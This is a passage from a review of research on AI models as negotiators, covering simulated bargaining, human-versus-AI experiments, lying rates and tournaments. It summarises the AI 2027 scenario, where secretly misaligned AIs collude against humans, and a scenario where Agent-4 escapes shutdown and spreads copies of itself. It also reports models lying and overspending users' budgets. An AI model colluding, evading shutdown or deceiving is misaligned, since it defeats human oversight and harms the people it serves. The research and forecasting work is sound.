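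Developers can avoid much of the marking problem by simulating negotiations. They can give each side secret point values and score every deal exactly, as Zhu and colleagues did in their business-school cases. The model can practise any number of times, but what it learns will depend on its simulated opponents. Suppose it can either demand 9 of the 14 points from an employer or propose a 7–7 split that everyone accepts. If 90% of simulated employers give in to the demand and the rest walk away, demanding 9 brings 8.1 points on average, so the model learns to insist. If only 60% of real employers give in, insisting brings an average of 5.4 points, less than the 7 it would get from an even split.

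An AI that practises against copies of itself can develop a different problem. Two copies might learn to begin by telling each other their reservation prices, which saves time and loses no deals. But if the AI opens the same way with a stranger, the stranger can take nearly all the gain from the deal.

There are good reasons to expect any lag to be small. A model that can manage a long software project should be able to keep track of twenty issues and work out from past offers which ones the other side cares about. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about how people negotiate. Human negotiators get poor feedback too, since they rarely find out what the other side would have accepted, yet some become very good. If general reasoning carries over to negotiation, the remaining weaknesses should lie mostly in judging strangers and refusing their requests. The trouble with refusing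 may be easier to fix, because developers can reward firmness in simulations, but nobody has a large record of the deals real people would have accepted from which a model could learn to judge them.

### When capable systems would still fight

Even if bargaining skill catches up, highly capable AIs might still fight each other. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined when this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They cite a hypothesis, named by the researcher Allan Dafoe, that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating. The hypothesis could be wrong if the AIs don't regard conflict as bad for them. For example, an AI that enjoys harming its rival may prefer a fight to any deal the rival would accept. The hypothesis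 could also be wrong if AIs become able to fight a destructive war before they can avoid one.

Capable AIs could in principle overcome problems of private information and commitment by letting each other inspect their reasoning and by binding themselves to their promises. Clifton and colleagues argue that adopting these methods early in a race between AIs may be too risky, since an AI that opens itself to inspection might also show an enemy how to attack it. They add that the computation needed to make a promise credible or prove a private fact may be too demanding even for advanced systems. Credible promises alone also would not prevent wars caused by spite or a failure to coordinate.

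Alignment would prevent some of these conflicts, such as those caused by spite that no human wanted. But aligned AIs might still start a war that none of their principals would approve of after thinking it over. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) covers failures of cooperative ability and failures to understand what people want from cooperation. People often make the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that whatever one side gains the other must lose. An agent that learned its principal's wishes from such a person might make the same mistake.

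Clifton and colleagues particularly want to stop aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions. Such lock-in is a problem for Kosoy's proposal to leave cooperation to the AIs, because a smarter successor can't undo an earlier system's irrevocable threat. Clifton and colleagues identify ways conflict could happen, and they acknowledge that the real disagreements are about how likely each one is.

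### Two obedient cars in a traffic jam

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) mathematically separates an agent's loyalty to its principal from its ability to work with other agents. It studies games in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 points and a beach road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's score by 3 points if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

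Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, the car on the motorway would get 6 and the other 2, for a total of 8 instead of 6. The car on the motorway could then give the other 2 points, leaving both with 4. Each car chooses the best route for its passenger given what the other does, but they miss this deal because they have no way to make it.

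For each agent, Sourbut and colleagues measure how closely its preferences match its principal's and how near it comes to the best response to the other agents. For the group, they measure how similar the agents' preferences are and how well the agents overcome the losses that selfish choices would cause. Each of these four measures can be high or low regardless of the others. They prove that even agents that are perfectly rational and perfectly aligned with their principals can lose almost all the available value. For example, in a harsh prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 99 points each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 100 while the other gets 0. Two rational agents will both defect, so each gets 98 points less than if both had cooperated.

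Even agents that cooperate perfectly can reach a deal that their principals would not consider the best overall, because the agents may give one principal more weight than the principals would. The deal would then be Pareto-efficient but lopsided.

The paper also tests its theory on randomly generated games. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than ability in games with about ten outcomes, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data than ability. Observing agents only alone or only together can't show how well they would do in the other setting. A company that tests its agent only on solo tasks therefore learns little about how it will bargain, unless the two skills rise together in real models. The mathematics doesn't determine whether they do, so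 finding out requires experiments.

### A treaty between rival AIs

*AI 2027* contains the best-known fictional treaty between AIs. The AIs negotiate it successfully, but it is a catastrophe for the people it supposedly protects. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in 2025 as a prediction, not a recommendation, and their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In the scenario's darker ending, China falls behind in the AI race and offers the United States unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because the leading American company argues there is no reason to stop while it is winning. Agent-5, the leading American AI, and its Chinese counterpart are both secretly misaligned. They agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its country to build up weapons.

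In 2029, after both sides have armed themselves, the AIs propose a peace treaty. They say they will design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to help both America and China flourish, and each country will replace its old AI with the new one under international monitoring. This is a clever answer to the commitment problem because neither AI has to trust the other's promises. Both will be replaced by a system built to serve them both. But Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs instead of the two countries, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

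The monitors could confirm that the chips were running Consensus-1, but they could not determine its goals. The AIs in this story are excellent negotiators but terrible representatives, while the loyal cars stuck in traffic had the opposite problem. The story assumes that two systems with different goals could find a compromise, verify each other's work and keep the plan secret, so it is not evidence that AIs would cooperate this easily.

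In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen instead. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for an international deal between all major powers. Like Shulman, the team looks to powerful states to make the bargain, but they are recommending a course of action, while Shulman was forecasting what governments would probably do. Under the plan, people would also settle the main terms before superintelligent systems exist to advise them or to make their own arrangements.

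### Bargaining with an AI that has its own aims

An AI might also negotiate for itself. In a 2023 essay, *We Don't Trade With Ants*, AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the common worry that a much more capable AI would have no more reason to trade with people than people have to trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places. Grace argues that people don't trade with them mainly because nobody can explain the job to them or agree on payment, whereas people and AIs can already talk to each other.

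Being able to talk does not make humans and AIs safe from each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein compare humans and misaligned AIs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to disable the other before the other can attack. They propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that each side would have future trade to lose. For example, if trade is worth 3 points a year to an AI and a successful attack is worth 20 points once, seven years of trade are worth more than the attack.

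This depends on people still having something worth buying. In *AI 2027*, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy by late 2029, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap. An AI that gains little from trade has less reason to respect the contract. Its growing power also creates the same commitment problem that a rising state's does. Because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has seen a war between humans and AIs, the two sides could easily disagree about who would win.

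AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, escapes shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then merges with a Chinese AI into a single organisation, with copies of both working throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can betray the other. Agent-4 considers whether to take over the world or make a deal with humanity for future resources, and it improves its chances of doing either by spreading copies of itself to dozens of countries. An AI with better alternatives to a deal gets better terms, so one that sincerely wanted a deal might prepare in much the same way as one planning an attack.

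The scenario's treaty also limits what each party can take. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Agent-4 can take at most 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese system at most 50%, with the rest going to humans through companies and markets. A superintelligence called Consensus-1 enforces these limits with robotic police, so the safety of humanity's share depends on how trustworthy Consensus-1 is.

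## Experiments that set AI against people

Researchers can partly test forecasts about AI negotiators by having AI systems bargain with people. The split of the surplus then shows whether the person or the model claimed more. Few studies do this. More often, researchers have people negotiate with people and models with models, then compare the results. As with self-play, that comparison can only show which group made more deals or created more value.

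### GPT-5 against business students

In the most direct contest, Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a chat window at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. The two sides had up to six rounds to agree, and each had information about only its own values and outside option. The students knew they were facing an AI.

In the first case, the student was selling a small apartment building and GPT-5 was the buyer. They negotiated only the price, and the buyer's limit was $200,000 above the seller's. In the 68 deals that the researchers analysed, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of that $200,000 and the students took the rest. GPT-5 had scaffolding in half of these deals. It averaged 62.4% with scaffolding and 58.1% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

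A lead of 20 points is unlikely to be luck, but some of it may come from the case itself. The students always played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer. The buyer had a special reason to want the property, which the seller could only guess at, so the buyer's role may be easier. Sessions between two students would have shown how much the role matters, but Zhu and colleagues report none for this case. The averages also leave out the 7 of 89 sessions that ended in an impasse, in which neither the student nor GPT-5 gained anything.

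The second case was a job offer with seven issues, including salary, location, start date and a temporary posting to another office. Students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. With only 40 deals, the 95% confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so GPT-5 could be slightly better than the students or a good deal worse.

This time students and GPT-5 each played both roles equally often, and the role seems to have mattered a lot. Students averaged 33,675 points as recruiters and 23,100 as candidates. That gap just misses statistical significance but is nearly twice the gap between students and GPT-5. If the apartment sale was similarly lopsided, the 60.3% overstates GPT-5's skill.

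The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that GPT-5 haggles better than people but loses that advantage when there are trades to find. Just before the hiring case, the students had coaching in exactly this kind of negotiation, which alone could explain why they did better. They also did the case as a take-home assignment, so some of them may have had help.

### Pairs of students and pairs of models

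Zhu and colleagues used another hiring case, about a firm that needs a temporary consultant, to compare how much value people and models create. A signing bonus is worth more to the candidate than the same amount of salary, up to the amount of the candidate's debt, and costs the firm only slightly more. The two sides also rank the possible offices and start dates differently. A pair that finds the right trades can create about $71,500 of joint surplus.

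The 23 student pairs averaged 87.4% of that maximum. In self-play, GPT-5 reached 96.0%, about $6,000 more than the students, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%, about $5,400 less. Of the 13 models tested without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, six did significantly worse, and the other four did not differ significantly from them.

These 13 models were not typical, because the researchers chose them after a screening that the students did not go through. They started with 326 models, of which 232 ran reliably. They gave each of these a property sale in which the two sides' firm conditions conflicted, so the only right outcome was no deal. Only 149 models walked away in all six attempts, and just 20 of those completed six clean runs of the consultant case itself. The researchers later narrowed this group and added newer models.

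Scaffolding helped the weaker models most. It consisted of two private prompts before each message. The first had the model list every offer so far and guess what the other side cared about, and the second had it plan its next move. In one negotiation, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and later cut it to $25,000. The candidate's agent noted the earlier offer, planned to hold the recruiter to it, and asked in its next message for the $40,000 to be restored. Even with planning, an agent could show poor judgement. In another negotiation, the recruiter's agent offered a salary of $148,000, added that it could go up to $150,000 that day on the same terms, and asked which number the candidate would accept.

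In the consultant case, scaffolding raised Claude Opus 4.5's average from 80.0% to 90.3% of the maximum, and with scaffolding no model did significantly worse than the students. But these averages include only the runs in which both sides recorded the same valid deal. All 23 student pairs in the human average did so, but the models sometimes failed to. Because a principal whose agent fails to reach a deal gets nothing from the talks, those runs can be counted as zero, which changes how the models compare with the students.

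| Model | Average among deals, without → with scaffolding | Deals in 20 runs | Average with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 → 0.948 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

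Claude Opus 4.5 still gains a lot from scaffolding. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals with it, but so many fewer that their principals would have been worse off on average. With 20 runs per model, a few more or fewer failures would change these figures substantially, so the table is stronger evidence that closing deals matters than that scaffolding hurts any particular model.

The extra prompts also made some models worse at arithmetic. In multi-issue games between different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80.0% of the time without the prompts and 56.8% with them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added notes and plans gave weaker models too much text to handle when they had to decide.

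### What lying earns

Zhu and colleagues also counted lies in the games between different models. A separate model compared each message with the sender's private instructions and flagged invented facts and false statements about limits. Bluffs about preferences and vague remarks, such as saying that the budget was tight, did not count. Grok 4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5 about 23, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Gemini 3 Pro about 40.

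Some lies were elaborate. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, claimed that the company's lawyers prohibited a temporary posting, although its instructions allowed one. Other lies simply misstated a price limit. In a negotiation over clearing storm debris, a homeowner with a budget of $17,000 insisted that $9,500 was the maximum, while the contractor called $8,875 an absolute minimum, although the real minimum was $7,000. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in multi-issue cases and 50 in the price-only case, perhaps because a claim about costs is hard to check and there is little else to talk about.

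Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, but the advantage was small. One extra lie per message was associated with a gain of 3.23 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differed by about 0.29 lies per message on average, which corresponds to less than one point. The estimate covers only multi-issue deals that left both sides better off, so it excludes any lie that drove the other side away. The lies may not have caused the gain, since a model that lies in a given negotiation may also be pushing harder in other ways.

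None of this shows whether the models are less honest than people, because these lie rates come from games without any students in them.

### Groups that never met

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models in a trading game. Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing a swap, and the other two decide whether to accept. If both accept, the program randomly picks one of them to trade with the proposer. The people kept their winnings. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

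Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but one values blue chips at 20 cents and the other values them at 90 cents. If the first player sells the second five blue chips for five green ones, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $2.00. If the seller demands eight green chips instead, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer only 50 cents. The joint gain is $3.50 in both trades, but a buyer who resents the second offer may refuse it, and then neither player gains anything.

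With three colours of chip, the human groups captured 59% of the largest possible gain and the best language-model groups captured 62%. The people proposed trades that looked fair, but these were refused more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that gave a lot away, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

A purpose-built program did better than either, capturing between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game. It kept a list of what each opponent's values might be, crossed off those that didn't fit the opponent's decisions, and proposed whatever trade had the highest expected gain for itself. Other players often refused, but its gains from the trades that went through more than made up for the refusals. The program assumed opponents would accept any trade that left them even slightly better off, which was correct because its opponents were copies of itself.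 It might have done much worse against the people, who cared about fairness.

The same doubt applies to GPT-4o, since a person who noticed its generosity could wait for the next offer and give little in return. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their figures of 62% and 59% do not show that GPT-4o would match two people when negotiating with them. Their result also may not apply to newer models. They tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini as well, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

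Supply-chain experiments give a similar comparison. In 2021, Davis and Hyndman published results from a game in which people playing a supplier and a retailer negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity before they knew how much customers would buy. Kirshner, Pan and Wu gave language models the same kind of task in *Talking terms*. They compared the agreed prices and quantities, the efficiency of the supply chain and the supplier's share of the profit, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article from the warehouse-equipment company Mecalux that quotes the researchers.

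The models used simple rules of thumb and mostly bargained much as people do, but they were more likely to reach agreement. This made the supply chain more efficient and potentially more unequal. Accepting lopsided offers can produce both effects. Suppose ten pairs each have 10 points to divide, and the final offer is 5–5 in five pairs and 9–1 in the other five. If people refuse the 9–1 offers, they collect 50 points, all evenly split. If models accept every offer, they collect 100 points, but half of their deals are lopsided. A researcher who measures efficiency will prefer the models, but someone whose agent keeps accepting 1 point may want one that sometimes refuses.

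Kirshner and colleagues also found that a supplier could gain if its agent was given an inflated figure for the supplier's costs. The retailer and the supply chain as a whole lost out, much as with the employer's lie about the cost of remote work. Here, though, nobody has to tell the agent to lie, because it can pass on the supplier's false figure without being told that it is false.

### How people treat an AI opponent

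People may also bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. In each round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. Each further offer cut the points to 60% of their previous value for the first player and to 40% for the second.

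Two purely selfish players would settle at once. If they reached the final offer, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer the first player 60 points one stage earlier, which would also be worth 36. The second player would keep the other 40, worth 16 after one delay. A first player who works this out opens by offering 16 points and keeps 84.

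People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. Of the 130 opening offers in each group, 27 proposed an even split with a human opponent and 9 proposed one with the AI.

People accepted offers of less than half about as often from GPT-5.4 (86.0% of the time) as from a human proposer (85.3%). GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in nearly every round. That is far more than the selfish calculation gives, but it is sensible when people might refuse an offer of 16.

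GPT-5.4 was less sensible when it answered offers. It turned down 41 of the 260 it received, and in 40 of these cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had refused. A typical counteroffer gave the other player 58 points and kept 42, which were worth only 16.8 after the delay, so GPT-5.4 could refuse 30 points to ask for 16.8. People made the same kind of refusal, which economists usually read as punishment for unfairness. Punishment might make sense if the same players will meet again, but here they changed partners every round and GPT-5.4 remembered nothing between rounds. The researchers ran it on default settings, without asking for extra reasoning, so it may be capable of better.

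Most AI negotiators will represent someone, so a third group of participants played an AI whose points could be paid to a person. Half the time, a participant's pay came from the earnings of an AI that had bargained with somebody else. People in this group accepted 97.6% of the unequal offers, compared with 86.0% when the AI's points went to nobody, but their own offers were not significantly more generous on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to concern for the person who would lose out.

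Confusion could also explain some of the result. Participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so anyone who thought this was the AI they were playing against had a selfish reason to let it win. Each group also had only 26 people, who each responded to about five opening offers, so the 130 or so decisions per group are weaker evidence than decisions from 130 different people would be.

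Earlier experiments had mixed results on how people respond to unfair offers from machines. Fu and colleagues describe three of them. In Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, and in Erlei and colleagues (2022), many people would pay to face a human instead. In Shen and Jin (2024), consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, apparently because they thought its prices were better informed. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found, as in Osaka, that people offer less when a language model will decide whether to accept.

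An AI that bargains as well as a person may therefore get slightly worse offers if it has to reveal what it is. This also makes the students' results harder to interpret, because knowing that GPT-5 was an AI may have made them greedier or less serious about the exercise. Secretly replacing GPT-5 with a person in some sessions would help separate its skill from the students' reaction to bargaining with an AI.

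Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated with language models playing suppliers. Most of the results resembled those of negotiations between two people. The models won higher wholesale prices only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange nothing but formal offers. People seem to have done worse when they couldn't talk, though it isn't clear whether this was because they couldn't explain themselves or because they couldn't learn about the supplier.

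### Do better models bargain better?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that bargaining ability does not improve with better models. Their evidence comes from negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer will pay at most $235,000, and the seller will accept no less than $225,000. The researchers took results for people from an earlier study and ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four OpenAI models.

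| Negotiators | Median price when they could talk | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $6,500 | $3,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $8,700 | $1,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The people split the difference, while the models mostly settled near the seller's limit. Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), which is flat, then steep, then flat again. Here *x* is the round, *y* is the price, *a* sets how suddenly the negotiator concedes, *b* how far, *c* when, and *d* the price around which the offers move. They used the curve to calculate how much of the negotiation each side spent holding firm. Human buyers held firm for about 64% of it and conceded in a burst. GPT-4.1-mini, as a buyer, held firm for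 less than 1% and conceded steadily, so an opponent can learn that waiting brings a better price.

But the house sale doesn't test whether models get better at creating value, because any price between $225,000 and $235,000 produces the same joint surplus of $10,000. It also doesn't test who claims more, because the models played themselves. GPT-4o-mini's two agents averaged $5,000 of that surplus, just as the people did. A median price of $225,000 might come from an excellent buyer, a hopeless seller or both. The prices do measure how evenly a model treats its two roles, but most principals want more than an even split.

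The choice of models further weakens the claim, because all four are small, inexpensive versions from one company and provide little evidence about what happens as models become much more capable. The only model in both studies, o4-mini, also did badly in *PieArena*, where it ran on a high-effort setting. It captured 78.0% of the possible surplus in self-play and averaged a 41.4% share against other models, the second lowest of the 13. Most of the conflict between the studies disappears when small models haggling with themselves over a price are considered separately from GPT-5 negotiating over several issues.

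This criticism does not affect two of Shah and colleagues' findings. Several of the models, playing the seller, revealed their lowest acceptable price early despite being told not to, which any competent buyer would exploit. The models also mostly ignored their bargaining position. When the researchers gave the seller a good alternative and plenty of time, and included details about the house, o4-mini's median price was $226,300. When they gave those advantages to the buyer instead, the price should have fallen, but it rose to $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. Zhu and colleagues did not vary either side's bargaining strength in this way, so their results do not show whether GPT-5 would have adjusted correctly.

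Their results show newer models creating more value, with exceptions. In self-play on the consultant case, GPT-4.1 reached 80.5% of the maximum and GPT-5 reached 96.0%. Grok rose from 85.4% to 94.3% between its third and fourth versions. But GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, reached only 92.4%. Against other models, it took 50.2% of the surplus on average, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in self-play than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

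Arithmetic improved much more than bargaining. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own deals 5.4% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so every time. But among the multi-issue deals that benefited both sides, Zhu and colleagues found no detectable link between calculating more accurately than the other side and getting the larger share. This is a small example of task skill rising without a matching gain in value claiming. It is weaker evidence about value creation, because a negotiator that can't add up its own points should have more trouble finding good trades.

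The best test of Shah and colleagues' claim uses a game where the joint surplus can change. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who makes a product for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer who resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows how strong demand is. A buyer who expects strong demand can pretend it is weaker to get a better price. To be convincing, though, the buyer may have to order too few units, and both sides then lose sales.

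According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ideal bargainers would agree within two of the ten available rounds even with this private information. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, and Liang and Xu conclude that "capability governs value creation". That conclusion contradicts the idea that better models bring no improvement, at least in the size of the surplus. The study cannot show how the models would do against people, because the researchers excluded them to keep human reactions from blurring the differences between models.

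### Professionals, real money and repeated dealings

None of these experiments tested AI against a group of professional negotiators. In the apartment sale, one of the 89 participants reported professional negotiating experience, and that person was not among the 68 in the main analysis. Fewer than a third of those 68 said they were taking an MBA, although the negotiation courses were MBA courses. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz as evidence that trained students do about as well as professionals. Even if that is true in a classroom case, professionals' advantage may come from knowing an industry and the people in it, and they can't use that knowledge in a case with invented facts.

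The stakes were also small. The $200,000 in the apartment sale was imaginary, and the students worked for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery. Qian and colleagues paid people $12.24 on average, and the Osaka participants earned about ¥2,300 for an hour. People facing the loss of a house or a job might prepare more carefully than these participants did, or become too anxious to bargain well. A language model has nothing of its own to lose, which could be an advantage when the outcome matters greatly to whoever it represents.

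Most of these negotiations were one-off, so the small gain from lying doesn't account for what happens if the lie is later discovered. Hard bargaining may also look better in these tests than it would between a supplier and a shop that renew their contract every year.

Each agent in the business-school cases also received its principal's wishes as an exact scoring formula, so these tests can't show how well an agent would find out what a real person wants. Project Deal, in which AI agents traded for real people, comes closer to testing this.

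New models also appear faster than researchers can organise experiments with people. Qian and colleagues' comparison, published in March 2026, used models from 2024. Contests between AI agents, such as a large competition run at MIT, can be repeated quickly with newer models, but they don't test AI against people. The newest model to face people in these studies was GPT-5.4, in Osaka, where it only had to choose a number between 0 and 100 or accept someone else's.

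## Tournaments between AI agents

Tournaments between AI agents can include thousands of negotiations, and pairing different models shows which one gets the larger share. The main questions are whether the more capable model wins and whether the joint surplus grows as models improve.

### Haggling over 600 products

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The numbers match those of a tournament in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues' *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an April paper that tested models from 2025. That paper does not extend *PieArena*; it has different authors, and its agents negotiate only a price.

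In each negotiation, the seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and neither knew the other's. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. Agents made formal offers separately from their messages, so it was clear which prices were binding. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. In 400 of these cases a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200 the seller needed more than the buyer could pay, so the right result was no deal.

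The table covers the 400 cases with something to gain. The last two columns count failed talks as zero.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
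| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, came first in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round. With a limit of $100, that means asking $304, then $192, then $141. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Such a high opening price might seem likely to drive buyers away, yet o3 also closed the most deals: 98.0% of the possible ones as buyer and 95.6% as seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer. It conceded fastest and finished in the fewest rounds, but it kept the smallest share and still missed 13.6% of the deals it could have made.

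Because price was the only issue, o3's larger share added nothing to the joint surplus, which could grow only if more worthwhile deals closed. In cases where no deal made sense, o3 as a buyer still got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. Each of these sales reduced the joint surplus because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did.

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small Qwen3 models to bargain. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then practised against GPT-4.1, with rewards based on the results. This restored their deal rate but lost some of the extra share. The researchers blame their reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

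### What a weaker agent costs its user

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how much money a person would lose by using the weaker agent. They had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer's average discount from the retail price was 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the same buyer paid 14.1% less than it had paid DeepSeek-R1. Two small Qwen models sold for about 7% to 8% less than DeepSeek-R1 had. Weak buyers lost much less than weak sellers, paying DeepSeek-R1 only 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Expensive houses dominate the averages, which cover the 39 cases that every pairing completed.

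The 14% is a fall in price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes it as lost profit. The loss of profit would be larger. Suppose a shop pays $80 for an item and normally sells it for $100. If its agent lets the price fall 14% to $86, the shop's profit drops from $20 to $6, a loss of 70%.

Comparing a 2025 reasoning model with GPT-3.5 shows little about how much a small upgrade would help. A second test used six versions of Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions generally got better prices, both as buyers and as sellers. Because all six versions come from one family, this is cleaner evidence that more capable models get better deals.

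o3 was again the best at moving the price in its favour, but here it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 earned more in total, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. The two studies' instructions may explain why o3 closed so many deals in one and so few in the other. The Yale prompt included expert advice on opening high, conceding gradually and knowing when to leave. *The Automated but Risky Game* deliberately used simple prompts to see what the models would do by themselves. A model's skill at closing deals may therefore depend on advice that its user has to know to give.

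Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. The smaller of the two Qwen models did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and o3 in 2.7%. In one example from Stanford HAI, an agent bought an iPhone for $900 for a buyer who hoped to spend $500. Models overspent only when the budget was below the full retail price, and in many of those cases the only correct choice was to refuse the deal.

A generous budget caused a different problem. Some buyer agents with a budget 20% above the retail price revealed it when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail. Others stopped bargaining as soon as an offer fell within the budget. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the best and worst results. A good negotiator would ignore the spare money, but here a user could get a better price by understating the budget to their own agent.

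### Flagship models from three companies

In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, when two models from the same company played each other, the more capable one won. GPT-5.2 got 64.8% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when buying from it.

Capability was a much weaker predictor of a model's share when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the best models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba with each other. Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while GPT-5.2 took 54.7% and 43.3%. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller, although all three models captured more than 98% of the possible surplus when playing against themselves. A model can therefore find an efficient contract and still give most of the gain to the other side. In *PieArena*'s cross-play, Zhu and colleagues also found that the newer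 GPT-5.2 took a smaller share than GPT-5.

Self-play results can be misleading. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus, but its negotiations with the other flagship models showed that this was largely because it is a weak seller rather than a strong buyer. Its high efficiency in self-play would therefore be a poor reason for a company to use it in sales.

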